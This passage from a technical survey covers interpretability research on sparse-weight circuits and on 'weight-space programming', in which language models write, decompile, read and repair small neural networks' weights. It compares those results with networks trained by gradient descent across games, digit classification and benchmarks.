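The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies its type. A programmer would do much the same by storing the type in a variable.

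Another circuit decides how many square brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Huang and colleagues' bracket program uses a similar method and has the same weakness, since a long text dilutes the average. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would fool the whole network. These lists also fooled dense networks of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

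The experiments also separate several kinds of growth:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| Higher total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

The middle row gives the most support to the idea that larger networks are more readable, but it describes an unusual kind of growth, in which the network gets wider and each unit has fewer connections. Companies that enlarge an ordinary language model add both nonzero weights and training text. The number of nonzero weights also understates how much information a sparse network holds, because the positions of those weights carry information too. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits.

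### Checking the small circuits

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with networks trained on simple stories. Sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, while on the third the advantage was smaller and less consistent. Drori then tried the removal procedure on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". The procedure can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the network has no reason to do.

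Extracting a circuit can also miss what the full network does. In a pronoun task with two names, Drori extracted circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. The full network also did well when both people had the same gender, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the extracted circuits scored close to zero on these sentences because they relied on a shortcut that the full network did not depend on.

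Drori blames the removal procedure, not the sparse training. Gao and colleagues used the same procedure on sparse and dense networks, so its flaw doesn't by itself explain why the sparse circuits were 16 times smaller. They also set each removed unit to its average activation, whereas Drori set it to zero, and Drori thinks averages may give more faithful results. Still, a small circuit is weak evidence of how the network itself computes its answers unless it also predicts the network's behaviour on other inputs, as the bracket circuit did.

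In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, found where the network's predictions changed in a large body of text, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places. A weight passed if the function also worked on new text. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse networks, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed. In two networks that Drori had trained with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one.

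Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description of this kind. Many of them have almost no measurable effect, but even among those with large effects, only about a quarter passed. The functions also show only when a weight matters, without describing what it contributes.

### Whether networks have to be dense

These results show that a network can reach a given accuracy at predicting text without dense weights, at least when it is small. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their network's sparse layers, each dense unit mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. Much the same computation can therefore exist in a fairly readable form and in a compressed one. They also trained 35 networks of different widths and estimated that cutting the number of active units from 64 to eight does not reduce accuracy if the layer becomes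 about 2.3 times as wide.

Limiting which units are active takes much less computation than limiting how many weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. Part of the reason is that a modern AI chip multiplies dense blocks of numbers about 16 times faster than it does other arithmetic, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think better engineering can reduce the difference but never eliminate it.

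Training can produce sparse networks instead of dense ones, but this is too expensive for the largest models, and sparse networks of that size might not stay readable. Gao and colleagues had difficulty preserving readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which remains a challenge according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. They mention that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

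Researchers can avoid some of the extra compute by using a sparse network to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network together with maps that translate its activations into those of a dense network. When they changed the sparse network's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the dense network became much more likely to produce the other mark. This is early evidence that the two networks share some mechanisms, but the dense network had only four layers.

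### How far the trends extend

Llama 3.1 405B has about 16,000 times as many weights as the largest network in *COGITAO*. Most measurements of how networks change as they grow come from networks closer to the small end of that range, trained on artificial tasks, simple stories or code. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) proposes a measure of how closely a network's vectors follow the structure of its input, but leaves open how the measure behaves in large pretrained models.

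Comparisons between existing language models are also hard to interpret. Hayes and colleagues' short programs predicted attention better in Llama-3B than in GPT-2, for example, but the two models differ in design and training data as well as size.

When training covers the parts of a problem well, larger networks often handle new combinations of those parts better, but not reliably and not for much longer chains of steps. The evidence about their internal workings is weaker. If networks became more like programs as they grew, a program of fixed length would predict the behaviour of larger models in the same family more accurately on the same task, including on unfamiliar inputs. None of these studies measures that in large language models.

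## Programs written into weights compared with weights found by training

Researchers who study a trained network don't know in advance which program, if any, its weights contain. They can instead write a known program into weights and compare the result with a network that learned the same task.

### From a compiler to a language model

People have turned rules into weights for decades. KBANN, which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik described in 1994, translated logical rules into a network's connections and starting weights. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues' decompiler does.

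Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions in the transformer's vectors. A variable with four possible values gets four dimensions, and the one for the current value holds 1 while the others hold 0. The program's operations become attention heads and hidden units, and a step that needs an earlier result goes into a later layer.

Compiled weights often have to be large, so that attention picks out one position instead of blending several. Suppose one position out of ten matches and gets a relevance score of s, while the other nine get 0. The matching position's share is then

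`e^s / (e^s + 9)`

This is 23% if s is 1, but 99.96% if s is 10.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to provide networks whose correct description is known, so researchers can check whether their tools recover it. A person still has to write the RASP program. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of simple video games, and the model wrote the weights of networks that play them. It did so in a single reply, without running any code or training anything. Takehi and colleagues call this weight-space programming, a term that also covers reading and editing weights.

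They compared the written networks with networks trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they led to a reward. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the scores:

| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
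| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

The longer PPO runs beat the written weights on two of the three games, so the table doesn't show that writing weights works better than training them. Other researchers have also reported a score of about 679 on Breakout with well-tuned PPO, though their scoring may differ.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers the original study's eight experiments unequal. Some rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, adds that several experiments let Astra write Python programs instead of working from the raw numbers.

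### Inside a written Breakout network

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the core experiments in three days. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra wasn't recalling a network from its training data, they also asked it for networks to play mirror-image and upside-down versions of Breakout. These networks averaged 515, while Astra's network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

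In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. The original study's network has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two of these track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network uses no information about the bricks.

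A network trained with PPO looks very different:

| | Written by Astra | Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
| Their median size | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| The largest | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

The size of the weights is a weak clue by itself. Because `relu(10*x) / 10` equals `relu(x)`, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. Zeros are a better clue because rescaling can't create them. But a dense network may also contain a short program among many weights that hardly matter, as Huang and colleagues found when they reduced 16 million lines to three. Weight-sparse training also produces mostly zeros, yet most of the remaining weights have no known short description.

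Goworek and colleagues ran a more direct test by having models decompile Astra's network. They gave the network to Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The two models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both wrote programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also described the network's strategy in the same way as Astra had when it wrote the weights.

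Networks that play badly gave the same result. Programs recovered from written networks that scored 14 and 1 matched those networks in every state tested, including their mistakes. So the match depends on the network's simple design, not on how well it plays. It also depends on the range of inputs. Astra's network switches its decision units fully on or off, and its programs match it even on impossible boards. Opus 5.5's network uses smaller weights at that stage, and exact rules describe it only on boards that can occur in a game.

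All the networks in this decompilation test had programs written into their weights. The results show that such networks are easy to turn back into programs, but they do not show that the same models would fail on a trained Breakout network.

Writing good weights also seems to depend on having a good program. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but the networks it wrote scored about 31. Astra, released two months later, wrote networks that scored half to two-thirds as high as its programs. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the new ability is translating a program into weights.

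### Handwritten digits

A few rules are enough to play Breakout fairly well, but nobody has a short set of rules for recognizing handwriting. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra to write a network that classifies handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any of the images. They compared it with two methods that use the 60,000 training images:

| Method | Correct on new images |
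|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| The same network, trained | 96.7% |

Astra's first layer detected strokes, loops and patches of ink, and its second matched them to several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognized 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s, but only about a fifth of the 9s.

Part of the gap comes from missing information. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) let Claude Fable 5.2 revise a network's weights up to 50 times. After each attempt, Claude saw how often the network confused each digit with each other digit in 10,000 training images. The three final networks classified between 88% and 91% of new images correctly. The model and the network differed from those in the first experiment, so the improvement isn't due to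 feedback alone.

The rules forbade fitting the weights to the data, but Claude could use some of its 50 steps to take measurements. It spent between 22 and 27 steps this way, then built its classifier from the results, so some of the final weights record statistics about handwriting. A programmer might write a rule that a 9 has a loop above a tail, but how much a slightly open loop should count against a digit being a 9 depends on how people write. Once the weights contain many such numbers, writing and training differ mainly in how one finds them.

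### Twenty unpublished games

Breakout is famous, so a model might know good strategies for it even if it has never seen the weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) used 20 unpublished puzzle games, with tasks such as matching colours or finding a way through a maze. Language models received each game's source code without the test levels. They then wrote either a Python program or a network's weights, and could revise their work up to three times after seeing how it performed.

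The fixed network had 57,289 weights. One of its blocks repeats 128 times, so a writer can use it as a loop, for example to spread a signal through a maze. In another condition, the models designed their own networks. These are the average success rates on the test levels for the four strongest models:

| Player | Success |
|---|---|
| Python program | 99% |
| Python program with limits similar to a network's | 91% |
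| Network designed by the language model | 79% |
| Written weights in the fixed network | 42% |
| Trained weights in the fixed network | at most 11% |

Astra was the best at writing weights for the fixed network, solving 56% of levels, while the four models' Python programs solved between 97% and 100%. The same network solved 90% when Lehmann trained it on the test levels as well, so it could have done better, and the difficulty was finding the right weights by reasoning.

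In the networks that the models designed themselves, 93% of the weights are exactly zero, and nine in ten of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Many weights form logic gates. For example, `1 - min(relu(x), 1)` computes "not x", and multiplying two signals computes "and". Lehmann calls these networks programs in network form. The same models did better in these games when they wrote ordinary programs under similar limits, so the network format had no visible benefit there.

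Trained weights scored low because training used only 15 to 30 level starts for each game, while the language models read the source code. The comparison therefore mainly measures the value of knowing the rules. It doesn't rule out that gradient descent could have learned the games from more varied data.

The written and trained networks handle colour differently. Lehmann redrew familiar levels in a new style, with different colours and shapes. A trained network's success rate fell from 92% to 13%, while that of Astra's written network fell by one percentage point. Most of the written channels that read colour apply the same detector to many colours, whereas every channel in the trained first layer treats all 16 colours differently. The written networks treat colour as a variable, as Marcus's symbolic rules do. The source code used to write the networks made clear that colours could change,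 but the levels used for training did not.

### What one training update does

A network has one obvious advantage over a Python program, which is that gradient descent can improve it. A language model could then supply the rules it knows and leave training to adjust the details. Lehmann tested this on 18 written networks:

| Change to the weights | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random noise, one ten-millionth of the typical weight | 31% |
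| Random noise, one ten-thousandth of the typical weight | 5% |
| First PPO update | 4% |
| Random change the same size as that update | 6% |

PPO did about as much damage as a random change of the same size, so the main problem is fragility. Much of the damage from the smallest noise came from weights that should have been exactly zero. The repeated block may make this worse because it runs 128 times, and an error of one ten-millionth that doubled on each pass would exceed 1 after 24 passes. Siegelmann and Sontag's hand-designed memory has a similar weakness.

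Written weights need not be fragile. When Lehmann asked for networks that could withstand noise, two of three models wrote networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise. But PPO's first update to these networks was also 10 to 100 times larger, and it still removed most of their success.

Training the models' own designs from random starting weights also failed. Astra's designs solved 89% of the test levels with Astra's own weights but 1% with trained ones. This is partly because of the logic gates. The output of `min(relu(x), 1)` is constant when x is below 0 or above 1, so small changes to x in those ranges don't affect the error. Many of the designs started with a gradient of zero, and others became unstable during training.

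These games were a hard test for PPO because a player gets a reward only for completing a level. The fine-tuning result comes mainly from three or four games, and a gentler method kept nearly half of the original success. Even so, weights that work as a program can be a very poor starting point for ordinary training.

### Reading trained weights

Reading a trained network is harder than reading one with a program written into its weights, though some of the first results made it look easy. In Goworek and colleagues' replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 named the game for all four trained networks in every attempt. Shuffling the weights reduced both models' performance to chance.

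Most of the information was in the first layer. Each input represents one type of object on one square of the board, and the prompt labels the types. If an object never appears on a square, that input is always 0, so training never changes the weights leaving it, just as in Marcus's copying network. The weights that did change therefore form a map of where objects appear. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) drew this map with a few lines of code and argued that a person could recognize most of the games from it.

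Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games they had chosen. Astra recovered the layouts but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to hit one.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether such readings rely on familiar datasets. He gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without the class names. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known image dataset in which classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus 5.5 named the dataset and found this division in the last layer's weights.

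Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model correctly grouped these four outputs but labeled them according to the usual order. For example, it labeled output 2 "bird", although that output now meant "airplane". It also misidentified three networks trained on pictures of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks.

The model's arithmetic was often good. It used averages stored in one network to work out that training had stopped after about three updates. By default, such an average keeps 90% of its old value at each update, so about 73% of its starting value (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) remains after three. Ahmed concludes that the model combines local arithmetic with prior knowledge and does not trace the computation from input to output. His results come mostly from single runs, and he didn't test Astra.

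Kundu found similarly mixed results with Opus 5.5. In all 15 attempts, the model's answer included the attention heads that copy earlier text, which are a real structure in the weights. But it answered "English" every time it was asked about the training language, although the three networks had learned Python code, romanized Japanese and English.

### Repairing a network without knowing its program

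In the most widely discussed result, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra used Python and ran the model on practice problems to do this.

Astra's change mainly stopped the model from repeating itself, and a similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, brought no real improvement. These results do not show that Astra understood how the model does mathematics. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes activations along a chosen direction. Barry (2026) got the same effect in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* with a standard optimization method,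 changing an eighth as many weights.

In Kundu's replication, Opus 5.5 raised the same model's score to between 51% and 58% by changing only its output stage. Among other changes, it made the choice of words more random and adjusted the scores for "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Two quite different edits fixed the same fault, so a successful repair doesn't show which mechanism caused the fault.

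### Answers that the weights alone can settle

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, compared written and trained networks across a much wider range of tasks. In their Weight Engineering Benchmark, a model must build, repair, merge, compress or analyse small networks. It may write programs to study the weights, but it may not train anything and may run a network at most 50 times. Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 cases.

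In 448 cases, the weights and the task description were enough to determine the answer, and Astra passed them all. Some involved a recurrent network with six hidden counters, and Astra had to calculate when the network's outputs would start to repeat. For example, two counters that repeat every 7 and 9 steps return to their starting point together every 63 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined them with the Chinese remainder theorem. It got all 20 right without running the network, even though some of the answers were above 10 trillion steps.

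Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights that came from training, but in 228 of the failures the answer also depended on how the network handled real data that Astra couldn't see. The count alone is therefore not enough to conclude that trained weights are harder to understand. When the weights came from training, Astra failed 31% of the time if the answer depended on hidden data and 6% if it did not. Hidden data would also cause trouble with ordinary programs, since nobody can tell how accurate a spam filter is from its code alone.

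Other failures came from bad assumptions. In one task, Astra had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. It averaged the weights of the two breeds, which fails in cases like this one:

| Class | Weights | Score for features (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Breed A | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Breed B | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Average of A and B | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Larger of each pair of weights | (2, 2) | 2 |
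| Another breed | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |

The averaged class loses to the other breed even though the picture shows breed A. Taking the larger weight in each position avoids this if the features are never negative. Astra failed all ten cases of this task, but when Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told it that the features were never negative, it found the better rule and passed eight. It had first failed because it missed this fact, not because the weights were unreadable.

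On 30 cases from the tasks where the original Astra did worst, it passed 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29. Choosing those tasks exaggerates the improvement, but such a large change means that the failures were partly due to the original Astra's limits as a reader, not just to the networks it was reading.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found a similar contrast with other models. The two best models scored 0.83 and 0.86 out of 1 for writing small networks, but only 0.40 and 0.57 for repairing existing ones.

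### Small networks and tidy problems

Networks with programs written into their weights are the clearest examples of the implementation view. Their units carry out rules that one can state separately from the network, and another model can recover those rules exactly. Trained networks of the same shape can look quite different, so a network's format doesn't determine whether its contents are a program.

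This doesn't prove that the trained networks contain no program. Their rules could be spread across many units, as in the recurrent network that stored five numbers in awkward combinations until Michaud and colleagues rewrote its weights. The strongest evidence of a difference would be a search that works on disguised written networks but fails to find a short program in a trained one. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani disguised some written networks by shuffling and rescaling their units, and Astra still passed every case, but they didn't run a matching search for complete programs in trained networks.

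The choice of tasks also favours programs. A game such as Breakout presents the board as a grid of 0s and 1s, and Lehmann's games have exact rules for drawing every object. His experiments also required the models to design the weights without fitting or search, which makes program-like weights more likely. Tasks outside games often favour programs too. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes written weights that steer a real tractor, but engineers were designing steering controllers by hand long before language models. Every control network that Opus 5.5 wrote or repaired in Kundu's study used a textbook method.

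Language has no such textbook method. Lehmann examined 21 networks that another group had written for language tasks and found that 99% of their weights were zero. The designers chose the features by hand, so these networks don't show what a written model of ordinary conversation would look like.

Size also limits the comparison. The largest network that Astra wrote in the original study plays Go on a small board and has about 1.5 million weights. Llama 3.1 405B has roughly 270,000 times as many. At the smaller size, a language model can still plan what each unit should do. Nobody has used this method to write a network that can do what a large language model does, so researchers can't yet compare written and trained versions of one.
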